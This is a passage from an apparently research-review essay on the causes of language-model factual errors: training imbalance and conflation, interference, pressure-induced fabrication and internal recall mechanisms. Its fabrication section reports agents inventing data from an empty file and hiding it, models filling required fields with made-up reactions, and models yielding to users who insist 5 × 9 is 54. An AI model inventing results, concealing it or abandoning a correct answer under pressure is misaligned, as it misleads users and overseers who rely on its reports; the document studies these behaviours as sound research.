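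These experiments show that imbalance in the training data causes errors, which surveys of finished models cannot show. But we cannot tell from *R* whether the model ever stored the rarer fact. If a model had learned nothing about Majorette, Dubai would be a sensible guess, since it is the right answer for five events out of six. This encoding failure would raise *R* just as much as if the model had stored "Istanbul" but answered "Dubai" because that association was stronger.

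### From invented facts to ordinary models

Zhang and colleagues used the law to predict errors in models that they had further trained on invented facts about times, places and other matters. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, which is like predicting a rate of 54% when the true rate is 50%. That is impressive, since the curve was fitted to random tokens. However, the team had set the imbalance in this test too. Nobody knows *P* for most real facts, because developers rarely publish their training data and people can word the same fact in many ways.

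The evidence for ordinary pretrained models consists of examples. The team questioned OLMo, an open model trained on a public dataset called Dolma. When asked to name outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo listed Fei-Fei Li but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The team counted 431 mentions in Dolma for the male version of the description and none for the female version. The count evidently missed relevant text, since OLMo correctly named Fei-Fei Li. DeepSeek-V3 provides a clearer case of conflation. When asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, who wrote a more famous paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay.

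The law also seems to conflict with the common experience that larger models make fewer factual errors. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics. Recall improved with model size and with the amount published on a topic, and these two factors explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. In the largest Llama model, 72% of references were fully correct, compared with 30% in an 8-billion-parameter version.

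Both findings can be true. A larger model stores more rare facts and so makes fewer errors overall, but a more common fact may still displace a rarer one if the imbalance is large enough. Smith, Shock and colleagues themselves explain recall as depending on how strong a fact's signal is relative to interference from everything else that shares the network's limited space. Many references in their data were real papers with a wrong year, journal or co-author. These could be conflations, but the scoring could not always distinguish a garbled memory of one paper from a chance resemblance to another.

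### Popular wrong answers and the rate expected by chance

If more common facts displace rarer ones, wrong answers should tend to be better known than the right ones. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. It measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its link to the film, song or player by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

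In about 40–70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the subject, the person or place it named was more popular than the right one. In 20–40%, the wrong answer appeared more often than the right one alongside the film, song or player in the question. For five other models, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 44–79% of errors.

Chance alone would produce much of the popularity result. If the right and wrong answers came at random from the same pool, the wrong one would be more popular about half the time, or slightly less because of ties. For hard questions, the baseline should be higher than half. The birthplaces that ChatGPT missed had articles in a median of 75 Wikipedia editions, compared with 132 for those it got right, so a randomly chosen birthplace would usually be more popular than the one it missed.

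The medians also differ by subject. The directors ChatGPT wrongly named for films were much less popular than the correct ones, with a median of 5 editions against 21. The birthplaces it wrongly named were more popular than the correct ones, with a median of 186 against 75, but it kept naming the same cities, and only 13% of these wrong answers were distinct. Someone who didn't know where an American basketball player was born might also guess a big city, without confusing the player with anyone.

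Co-occurrence is better evidence because it would arise far less often by chance. A randomly chosen director will hardly ever share more articles with a film than its real director does. On films and songs, only about 5–16% of the other five models' errors named a wrong answer more closely linked to the subject than the right one, but even that is probably well above chance. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model may name a film's producer instead of its director, which would conflate two people connected with the same film. On birthplaces, the figure was 33–47%, but the comparison is weak because many players share only an article or two with their home towns. The study reports no chance rate for either measure and describes its findings as correlational.

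ChatGPT was also more confident in wrong answers that had a stronger link to the question, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. The other models showed weaker correlations, and the pattern disappeared for birthplaces. But confidence alone is a poor sign of a competing memory, because post-training can make a model more confident in a wrong name without teaching it anything new about the person named. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after post-training. Afterwards, the models made 10 to 35 times as many errors to which they assigned a probability of at least 95%, and 68.4% of these errors recurred when the researchers sampled the answer again.

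### Similar scientists

A stronger test checks whether the model has learned the facts that should have prevented the error. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described someone in terms that fitted both scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who made major contributions but did *not* formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein.

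When given only the two names, the models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of questions, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. When also given both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst answered 3.4% of questions wrongly. So the models could handle the logic, including the "not", and had trouble mainly when they had to recall the facts.

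Two further questions checked whether the model knew the deciding fact about each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, answered both correctly for 76.3% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those cases. Such errors cannot easily be encoding failures. They made up 61% of that model's errors, and between 36% and 80% across all eight configurations.

Fame did not explain the errors. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of all the questions but in only 45–57% of the errors, depending on the model, so the models erred less often when the wrong scientist was more famous. Hu and colleagues conclude that models are misled by links between a person and a particular award, employer or field.

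Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and differed in one, then varied how often further training linked a shared fact to one person rather than the other. The more often training linked the fact to one person, the more the model favoured that person when a question mentioned it. All three models showed this effect, though it was nearly ten times as large in the strongest as in the weakest.

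They also found such misleading words in real questions. One asked for a musician who had recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The correct answer was Rod Stewart, but the model answered Eric Clapton, possibly because it linked Clapton more strongly with the label. Removing a word that had caused an error often weakened the wrong answer and strengthened the right one, whereas removing an influential word from a question the model had answered correctly more often left no clear answer. A detector based on this difference reached an AUROC of 0.910 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on questions where the model had learned both facts. Strong links alone did not predict error, because single words influenced right answers about as much as wrong ones.

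Both studies ask the model to choose between two people, so a wrong answer is almost always the other person. They show that offering a second person can make a model get a fact it knows wrong, but not how often models bring up the wrong person when the prompt doesn't name one.

### Another state's number

In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) looked for unprompted rivals in questions about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Medicaid's income limits differ by state, so Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 153 questions in all. Each model answered every question twice, without reasoning or searching.

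For 25 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure both times it was asked, and Claude did so for 10. For instance, when asked about the limit for infants in New Mexico, GPT gave New York's limit of 405% of the poverty level.

The number of substitutions depends heavily on which other explanations for a matching figure are ruled out. For example, Claude gave 41% as a limit for parents in Oklahoma, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. Counting every match with another state would have produced 47 substitutions for GPT and 37 for Claude. Feng first ruled out the state's own earlier figures, alternative ways of reporting the same limit, and standard federal figures. A stricter check, which excluded any number in the state's own official records, left 15 substitutions for GPT and 8 for Claude.

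Even some of these matches may be coincidences. Each limit takes 30 to 36 different values across the country, and Feng accepted a match under either of two reporting methods, so a plausible guess could easily match one of the values. Feng also tested whether figures that a model gave correctly for their own state were more likely to appear in its answers about other states, as overshadowing would predict. Feng found no significant effect, but only 35 states had a figure that no other state shared, which was too few for a sensitive test.

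Other papers found many mix-ups between similar names but did not trace them to training data. *FactNet* (2026) attributed 34% of the wrong GPT-4o answers it checked to confusion between related entities with similar names, and 28% to substituted dates, such as a death date for a birth date. *REPAIR* (2026) describes models that swapped the proteins BCL1 and BCL2, or CDK6 and CDK4. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) found many model answers in Japanese that replaced one name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), three models reliably read a slightly altered name as that of the well-known person it resembled. This helps if the user mistyped the name, but it could cause a conflation if the name belongs to someone else.

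### Decoding against overshadowing

Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a method called CoDA to counter overshadowing without retraining the model. It hides one word of the question at a time and compares the model's probabilities with and without it. If they stay much the same, the model has probably neglected that word. CoDA then scores each plausible next token *y* by

log *p*(*y* | full question) − log *p*(*y* | question with the word hidden)

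Suppose someone asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and the model gives "Bengio" a probability of 0.5 and a correct name 0.2. With "African" hidden, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.02. Bengio scores log(0.5/0.6), or −0.18, and the correct name scores log(0.2/0.02), or 2.30, so the correct name ranks higher.

On questions about invented dates, CoDA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 41.4% to 65.0%. This suggests that the model had stored many of the answers it failed to give, since subtraction cannot supply a date the model never learned, except by luck. Accuracy also rose from 28.8% to 41.9% on a test that asks for a well-known proverb with an unusual ending, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions about documents in which researchers had replaced a name. Those two tests measure whether a model follows the text it is given when that text conflicts with its memory, which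 is a different problem from confusing two stored facts.

CoDA improved accuracy on ordinary trivia only slightly, from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On two broader tests, accuracy fell by between one and two points. When CoDA predicted an error, it was right only 18–53% of the time, and the method worked less well as the imbalance grew. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on ordinary trivia, or CoDA misses most of the errors that overshadowing causes.

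### Interference in people and models

Psychologists study a similar competition, called interference. In proactive interference, old information disrupts the recall of new information, as when someone gives a former phone number. In retroactive interference, new information disrupts the recall of old information. Feng's models made errors that resemble the proactive kind. Claude gave the state's own figure from an earlier year for 12 of the 51 questions about parents' limits, and GPT did so for 13.

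In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read a series of values in which later entries replaced earlier ones, and then had to give the latest. Accuracy fell towards zero in proportion to the logarithm of the number of outdated values, and the wrong answers were typically old values, according to *Learning to Forget* (2026). Telling the models to disregard the old values hardly helped. Outdated information also interferes with people's memory, but people's performance levels off, apparently because they can break outdated associations.

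*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that proactive interference did more harm than retroactive interference in all 39 models tested, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Under proactive interference, the models gave early values in place of recent ones, whereas under retroactive interference their errors were mostly failures to retrieve the value.

All of this happened within the context window, where the order of the entries matters, whereas overshadowing depends on how often facts appeared in training. Overshadowing also differs from the misattribution in Donald Thomson's case, which came from a single television appearance rather than repeated exposure. The closest human parallel is probably calling the white of an egg the yolk, which people do because they give the word "white" too little weight and fall back on a familiar response.

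### Whether conflation is a form of retrieval failure

A single error can be both a conflation and a retrieval failure, so each needs its own test. If a model dates Hodgkin's prize to 1963, an experimenter could train a second model on the same text with Goeppert Mayer's year changed from 1963 to 1961. If the error also changed to 1961, the year must have come from her. Separately, the experimenter could test whether any cue that did not give away the answer brought back 1964. The two results together would identify the error:

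| | A cue brings back 1964 | No cue brings back 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| **The error changes to 1961** | Retrieval failure with a strong competitor | Conflation after an encoding failure, or a false link stored in training |
| **The error stays at 1963** | Retrieval failure followed by a guess | Probably an encoding failure followed by a guess |

Hu's and Tong's teams studied errors on facts the models knew. These errors fit the first description, a retrieval failure with a strong competitor, because the models could state the facts separately and removing a misleading word often helped. Conflation is not a separate mechanism for such errors. Feng's wrong-state figures are harder to classify because the study did not test whether the models had stored the right figures.

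The best evidence for a separate mechanism would be an error that persists after the fact it was borrowed from is erased. A model might, for example, give Goeppert Mayer's year, 1963, for Hodgkin instead of 1964. If the model answered 1964 once Goeppert Mayer's year was erased from its weights, the two years had been competing. If it still answered 1963 for Hodgkin, under every wording, training had attached the wrong year to her, which would be much closer to human misattribution. Persistence under rewording is not enough by itself, since *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) attributes persistent errors to memories that are either absent or inaccessible. The subject's popularity doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that errors driven by association arise mainly on popular subjects, for which a model has probably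 stored both the right answer and many competing ones.

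## Evidence for fabrication from experiments that apply pressure

The usual explanation for fabrication is pressure to answer. To test it, researchers first need to know how often models guess without that pressure.

### Guessing without pressure

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult questions about law, health, business, software and other subjects. The score is based on right answers minus wrong ones, and abstaining costs nothing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

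wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

This rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of them on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* announced its results in November 2026. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

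A model with a high rate can still answer most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the best overall score, answers 79% of the questions correctly and scores 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. A low rate also doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, one of the lowest on the test.

The rate also depends on how a developer trains a model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so the 51% is not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.)

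These figures set an upper limit on fabrication, because some of the wrong answers will be retrieval failures or conflations. They still show that leading models often answer wrongly when they could have abstained without penalty. To measure the effect of pressure, an experimenter has to keep the model's ignorance constant and change only the pressure.

### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, did this by asking 13 models about information that was missing from the text they were given. One set of inputs consisted of 40 invented social media posts. Each came with counts of likes and replies, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

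1. A few sentences of prose.
2. A form in which every field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence".
3. A form with required fields, including a sentiment chosen from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

The forms were in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data in named fields. GPT-5.5 fabricated a reaction in one of its 40 prose answers and in none of the forms that let it avoid reporting one. When the fields were required, it fabricated a reaction in all 40 forms, for example by reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had never seen.

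| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Only GPT-5.5 went from almost never fabricating in prose to always fabricating in the required form. Nine of the 13 models fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could not raise their rates much further. Haiku often described imaginary reactions in prose, but it refused to fill in the form all 40 times and explained why the fields had no honest answer. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials.

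The 100% figures partly result from the experiment's design. The form has a fixed list of sentiments and no "unknown" option, so it allows no honest answer, and any model that fills it in counts as fabricating. The form therefore measures whether a model will break the format rather than invent a value.

A second set of inputs, 20 customer support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, is more revealing because its fields allowed different kinds of answers. GPT-5.5 chose a customer sentiment from a fixed list on all 20 tickets and invented a complaint on three. It never invented a quotation, and wrote "no quote available" instead. So its answers usually reflected the missing evidence when the field allowed free text. Some of the sentiments may not strictly be fabrications. For example, GPT-5.5 called one customer "frustrated" when the ticket was marked high priority and recorded three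 earlier contacts, which is a reasonable inference from thin evidence.

None of the three Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets, although Sonnet had done so for 90% of the social media posts. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose, while Opus wrote its own short form stating that the data was insufficient. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals did not come from a general reluctance to use forms.

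Adding an "insufficient evidence" option is a simple fix that worked for GPT-5.5 but did little for the open models. Usman also ran five of the open models with software that blocked any token the form did not allow, so that they could not refuse in prose. In about 200 trials, they never used the option for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they used it 12 times for the level of controversy. Usman concludes that the models avoid the option where using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that they may not have detected that the replies were missing, in which case the option could not help them. The same five models fabricated in 82–100% of their prose answers.

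A written prohibition was no more reliable. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say plainly when there was no reaction data. When the fields were required, four models fabricated as often as before. Microsoft's Phi-4 obeyed by leaving every field empty, and its fabrication rate fell from 100% to zero. Each model had only ten trials with this instruction.

*PhantomFill* is a small study by one independent researcher, with invented inputs from two domains. Another model graded the prose answers, and the commercial models ran inside their makers' coding tools, which may add their own instructions. GPT-5.5's change from one in 40 to 40 in 40 is far too large to be due to chance. It is much less certain how many other models would behave the same way.

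### Inventing data and concealing it

An order to finish puts a different kind of pressure on a model than a required field does. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. The models worked as agents, able to run code, read files and write a report over many steps. In one task, the data file contained nine column headings and no data. Anthropic's model reported loading 2,400 rows. It then gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that appeared nowhere in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

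The experiment used three tasks with empty or badly incomplete data. One version of the instructions ordered the models not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before the report was complete. The other version left out this order, to test its effect. Each model attempted each task three times with each version, giving 63 runs per version.

| Outcome | With the order to finish | Without it |
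|---|---|---|
| Completed with synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |
| Undisclosed fabrication | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the order determines whether models admit to inventing data, but not whether they invent it. A report that labels its numbers as placeholders does not present them as true, so on this reading the order mostly turned open invention into factual errors. But the label may not help a reader much, because the models often disclosed a problem in a separate section and left their conclusions and recommendations unchanged.

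The order may have increased inventing as well as concealing. The two rows of the table may be separate categories, with the first counting only the runs in which the model disclosed the synthetic data. In the first round with the order, the rows contain 12 and 5 runs, for a total of 17 of 21, which is exactly the share of missing-data runs that the benchmark's main results count as unsound. If the categories are separate, models invented data in 49 runs (78%) with the order and 37 (59%) without it. The order would still have increased concealing far more than inventing.

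The 63 runs are also closer to 21 independent observations, because the three attempts at a task nearly always led to the same decision about whether to invent data. The researchers labelled the outcomes themselves and did not measure how well they agreed with one another.

Even on the most favourable reading, models invented data in more than half of the runs where nobody had ordered them to finish. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards completing a task over stopping, which would be an internal form of pressure. This is plausible because most grading rewards guessing, but the experiment did not vary training, so it did not test this explanation.

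### A transcript with no usable signal

In many studies of fabrication, the model may have picked up a clue that the experimenters missed. De and Pavuluri (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, ruled this out as far as they could. They used recordings of 51 people reading standard sentences aloud while holding one hand in cold or warm water. The sentences, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", have nothing to do with pain, and the experimenters assigned them at random. A simple classifier could predict pain from the sound of the voice slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.622. From the transcript alone, the AUROC was 0.489, no better than chance.

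Seven models read the transcripts and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 or abstain. When asked neutrally, six of them abstained at least 99% of the time. All seven could also do the task when the speaker stated a pain rating, extracting the number at least 93.9% of the time.

De and Pavuluri then applied three kinds of pressure to one transcript from each speaker, using three wordings of each kind. In one kind, a physician needed a rating immediately and the model was not allowed to abstain. They counted an answer as a confident fabrication if the model gave a score and reported confidence of 0.7 or more.

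| Model | Abstained when asked neutrally | Abstained when told to answer (lowest and highest of three wordings) | Confident fabrications when told to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92–100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 90–100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 29–100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 18–100% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 14–92% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 29–45% | 53% |
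| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 0–45% | 76% |

The wording of the physician's demand had a large effect. GPT-5.2 abstained on 18% of the transcripts under one version and on all of them under another, so a researcher who had tried only one version would have reported either a collapse or perfect resistance. This is a reason for caution about *PhantomFill*, which used one wording of each form.

The models' stated confidence distinguishes two kinds of compliance. When GPT-5.2 obeyed the order to give a score, its average stated confidence was 0.27. In a follow-up test that varied the patient's described ethnicity, every score it gave was 1, which is a sensible guess for a model ordered to answer, since 1 was the most common rating in the recordings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B gave scores with an average confidence of about 0.76. In one case, a model rated the speaker's pain at 10 with complete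 confidence, apparently because the sentence contained the words "10 inches". That answer did have a basis, though an irrelevant one, and it resembles the under-specification that Reason describes in people.

The other two kinds of pressure are harder to interpret. One prompt mentioned intake notes reporting significant pain, and in another the user estimated the pain at about 8. Llama 3.1 8B gave a confident score in 99% of trials that included the user's estimate. But a model that repeats this estimate has received some information about the patient, even if the transcript contains none, so its answer could be misplaced trust rather than invention.

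De and Pavuluri note that neutral questions did not show which models would fabricate confidently. Six of the seven looked equally trustworthy until the researchers pressed them. But the confidence a model states may not match its internal uncertainty, and all seven models are well behind current ones.

### Insistent users

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) tested a more recent range of 60 models in scenes where a user sends four prewritten messages, each more insistent than the last. Six language models coded whether the tested model held its position or gave it up. Their codes agreed closely with Parikh's on 198 transcripts.

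Newer models gave way less often. The rate of giving way had a rank correlation of −0.64 with a public index of model capability in the first three scenes and −0.69 in six later scenes, which Parikh had preregistered as a replication. The pattern also held within most companies' model ranges. Capability tracks release date too closely for the study to show which one matters.

Only two of the nine scenes concern false facts. In one, a user who teaches mathematics insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In the other, a parent has told a child that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere and wants the model to agree. The remaining scenes involve requests, such as one for a false doctor's note, or plans, such as leaving nursing school to run an online shop. Under Parikh's rules, a model that apologised for its warnings about the shop had given up its position, but it had not necessarily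 said anything false. The overall rates, 22% in the first set and 34% in the second, are therefore not rates of factual error.

The model could not know the answer in the experiments with the missing replies, the empty file and the pain transcripts, but in the multiplication scene, any modern model can work out that 5 × 9 is 45. If it accepts 54, it has made a factual error under pressure that ignorance does not explain. This is not fabrication as defined here, and treating every error under pressure as fabrication would hide the difference. In 43% of the cases in which models gave way in this scene, they did so in their first reply, before the user had repeated the claim and the pressure had built up.

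### No fabrication in 5,760 answers

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found no invented facts in 5,760 answers to questions about information missing from the text the models were given. Eliav generated a fictional reference work with entries on 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. Five models received extracts of between about 2,000 and 512,000 tokens, as far as their context windows allowed, then answered questions about facts that were in the extract and facts that were not.

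The test was less varied than the number of answers suggests, because it repeated the same 120 such questions, 20 at each of six lengths, across models, formats and runs. More seriously, a model that refused to answer anything would also get a perfect score, and refusals increased sharply with length. When a question contained a false detail for the model to correct, Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 0% with the shortest extract to 89.6% with the longest the model could take.

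This concern is weaker for shorter extracts. With extracts of up to 64,000 tokens, the models answered 98–100% of the questions about facts that were present, so they were abstaining selectively, at least on simple questions, and the absence of fabrication is a real finding. At the greatest lengths, some of that absence probably reflects a general tendency to refuse.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) found much the same with short documents. They replaced one detail in each document with a visible "redacted" mark and asked 14 models for the missing detail, again without pressing them for an answer. The models abstained or hedged 96.6% of the time. With the detail restored, they answered correctly 99.2% of the time.

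The same models differed enormously when a question mentioned an invented person, place or work and came with no document. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards restraint and well-judged confidence, their scores on these questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Amazon's Nova Pro came first of the 14 on redacted documents but tenth on invented names. Looking for a fact in a supplied text is apparently a different task from judging whether the weights contain it. (The automatic scoring was imperfect, and agreed only moderately with human coders.)

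A supplied text cannot be the whole explanation, because the models in *PhantomFill* also had one. Haiku 4.5, which was tested in both experiments, never invented a fact about the fictional solar systems, but it described imaginary reactions to the social media posts in 55% of its prose answers. The type of question probably accounts for much of the difference. Eliav asked for specific details that no reader could guess, such as the name of a star. Usman asked how people were reacting to a post about a familiar topic, such as parenting or personal finance. A model can easily produce a plausible answer from the post itself. The scoring also differed, since Usman counted any description of the reaction as a fabrication.

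The null result is therefore good evidence that current models can say when a specific fact is missing from a text, if they are free to do so. This is consistent with the effect of required fields, because Eliav always left the models that freedom. Nobody has yet tested the two explanations together by asking for the missing star names in a form that requires an answer.

### Pressure as a cause and as a condition

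Like the stressors that Reason describes, pressure is neither necessary nor sufficient for error. Models fabricated in prose when nothing forced them to, and some refused to fill in a form that required an answer.

Many human reliability methods start from a basic error rate and multiply it by a performance shaping factor for each adverse condition. For the social media posts, required fields multiplied GPT-5.5's rate by 40, left Sonnet's roughly unchanged and reduced Haiku's from 55% to zero. No single factor fits all three, so the usual calculation would fail here, and a company would have to measure the effect separately for each model and probably for each kind of form.

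Some of these errors look like violations. In one SciIntegrity task, the model Kimi was analysing measurements of flame speed and noted a sudden jump that contradicted the expected physics. It then presented the jump as evidence of two types of combustion, without considering measurement error. A person who did this would seem to have knowingly broken a rule of research. The written trace shows that the model had detected the anomaly, which is not clear for most errors, but it doesn't show that the model meant to mislead anyone.

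Conflicting instructions complicate the comparison. When a prompt forbids guessing and a form requires a value, every response breaks one of the two rules. Haiku's honest refusal broke the required format, and a program waiting for a completed form would have treated it as a crash. Safety regulators advise employers to drop unworkable rules of this kind.

Psychologists who study similar pressure on eyewitnesses use "forced confabulation" to mean making up an answer because an interviewer insists on one, which differs from the clinical meaning of "confabulation". In *Interviewing Witnesses* (Zaragoza et al., 2001), participants watched a film and were then asked about events that had not happened in it. Many resisted answering, but the interviewer insisted that they guess. A week later, some remembered their invented answers as part of the film, and more did so if the interviewer had confirmed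 the answers at the time.

When they answer, these witnesses resemble GPT-5.5 filling in a required field. The false memory they later form has no direct counterpart in the model, because the conversation doesn't change its weights. The nearest equivalent is in the records the model fills in. Once "frustrated" is in a customer database, neither a person nor another model reading the entry can tell that the form offered no other option. In a long conversation, a model may also lose track of which words were its own, as Ranjan and colleagues found with word pairs.

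Pressure causes some false statements, in the sense that removing it prevents them. GPT-5.5's results with the two forms show this, as does the drop in undisclosed fabrication when the order to finish was removed. But pressure is not a mechanism like retrieval failure or conflation, because it does not explain why the model lacks the information or where the invented content comes from. Its effect depends on what the model knows. A model with no relevant information may invent a value. One with partial knowledge may guess correctly, as GPT-5-mini sometimes did when told to make its best guess. A model that knows the answer may still give in to a user who insists on 54.

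The experiments mostly removed information from the text given to the model, whereas most everyday factual questions depend on what the model has stored in its weights. None of them combined pressure with a separate test of what the model has stored. An experimenter could use a passage test like the one Calderon and colleagues developed to sort facts into stored and missing, then ask about each fact with an optional field and a required one. If pressure only exposes ignorance, nearly all of the additional errors should concern missing facts. If it also disrupts recall, errors on stored facts should increase as well. A model that left the year of Hodgkin's prize blank in the optional field and entered 1963 in the required one would count as fabricating only if the passage test had also failed to elicit the correct year, 1964.

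## Whether the kinds of error look different inside the model

The tests described so far use a model's answers or its training text. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity as it answers, and alter that activity to see how the answer changes. If retrieval failure, conflation and fabrication are separate mechanisms, they should look different in these measurements, which were not used to define them.

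### How a model recalls a fact

A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and passes it through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer makes two additions:

new representation = old representation + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a block of artificial neurons that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model computes the scores for the next token from the representation at the last position.

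Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The models reach "Apple" in roughly three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. Their MLPs add information about Beats Music to the representation at the last token of its name.
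2. That information passes to the last position in the sentence, where the answer will appear. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the same position a few layers earlier.
3. Upper layers read out the attribute that fits the relation, which is "Apple".

Researchers can see the enrichment by converting the representation of a name directly into word scores, as though the model were about to produce its next token. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it.

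A network can contain information at some point without using it there, so Geva and colleagues tested which pathways the model uses by blocking them. They set the attention from the last position to the subject's name to zero over a few neighbouring layers, left the rest of the network unchanged, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. If the probability hardly changed, the pathway did not matter. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35–45%, and did so in earlier layers, so the team concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

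This account comes from about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly. The final readout followed the described pattern in about 70% of them. The details also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs matter most in GPT-type models but finds that Alibaba's Qwen models rely more on attention.

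### Errors that follow the path of recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* extends the blocking test to errors. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but training text links him with Chicago so often that the model may produce the city through the same steps it would use for a true fact. A model that says the obscure Brenda Johnston was born in "Portland" has learned no such link between her and the city.

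Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed 12,293 factual statements. The researchers then blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token shifted. They called an error "associated" if the shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 (16%) were associated.

Next, they tried to tell each kind of error from correct answers. For this they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity, as well as two cruder signals. The scores are AUROCs:

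| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

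Unassociated errors are fairly easy to detect. Associated errors look so much like correct recall that the two cruder signals do no better than chance, and the best probe does only moderately well. A detector could therefore get a good overall score while missing most associated errors, such as the one about Obama's birthplace. The paper concludes that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling something, and is a much weaker sign of whether what it recalls is true.

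Part of this result is circular. The team defined associated errors by blocking attention from the name, so attention from the name was bound to matter more for them. The team acknowledges this and reports two further interventions, which corrupt the representation of the name and the representation at the last position. Both changed the output much more for associated errors and correct answers than for unassociated errors. Corrupting the name is only a partly independent check, because it also spoils the information that attention would have carried.

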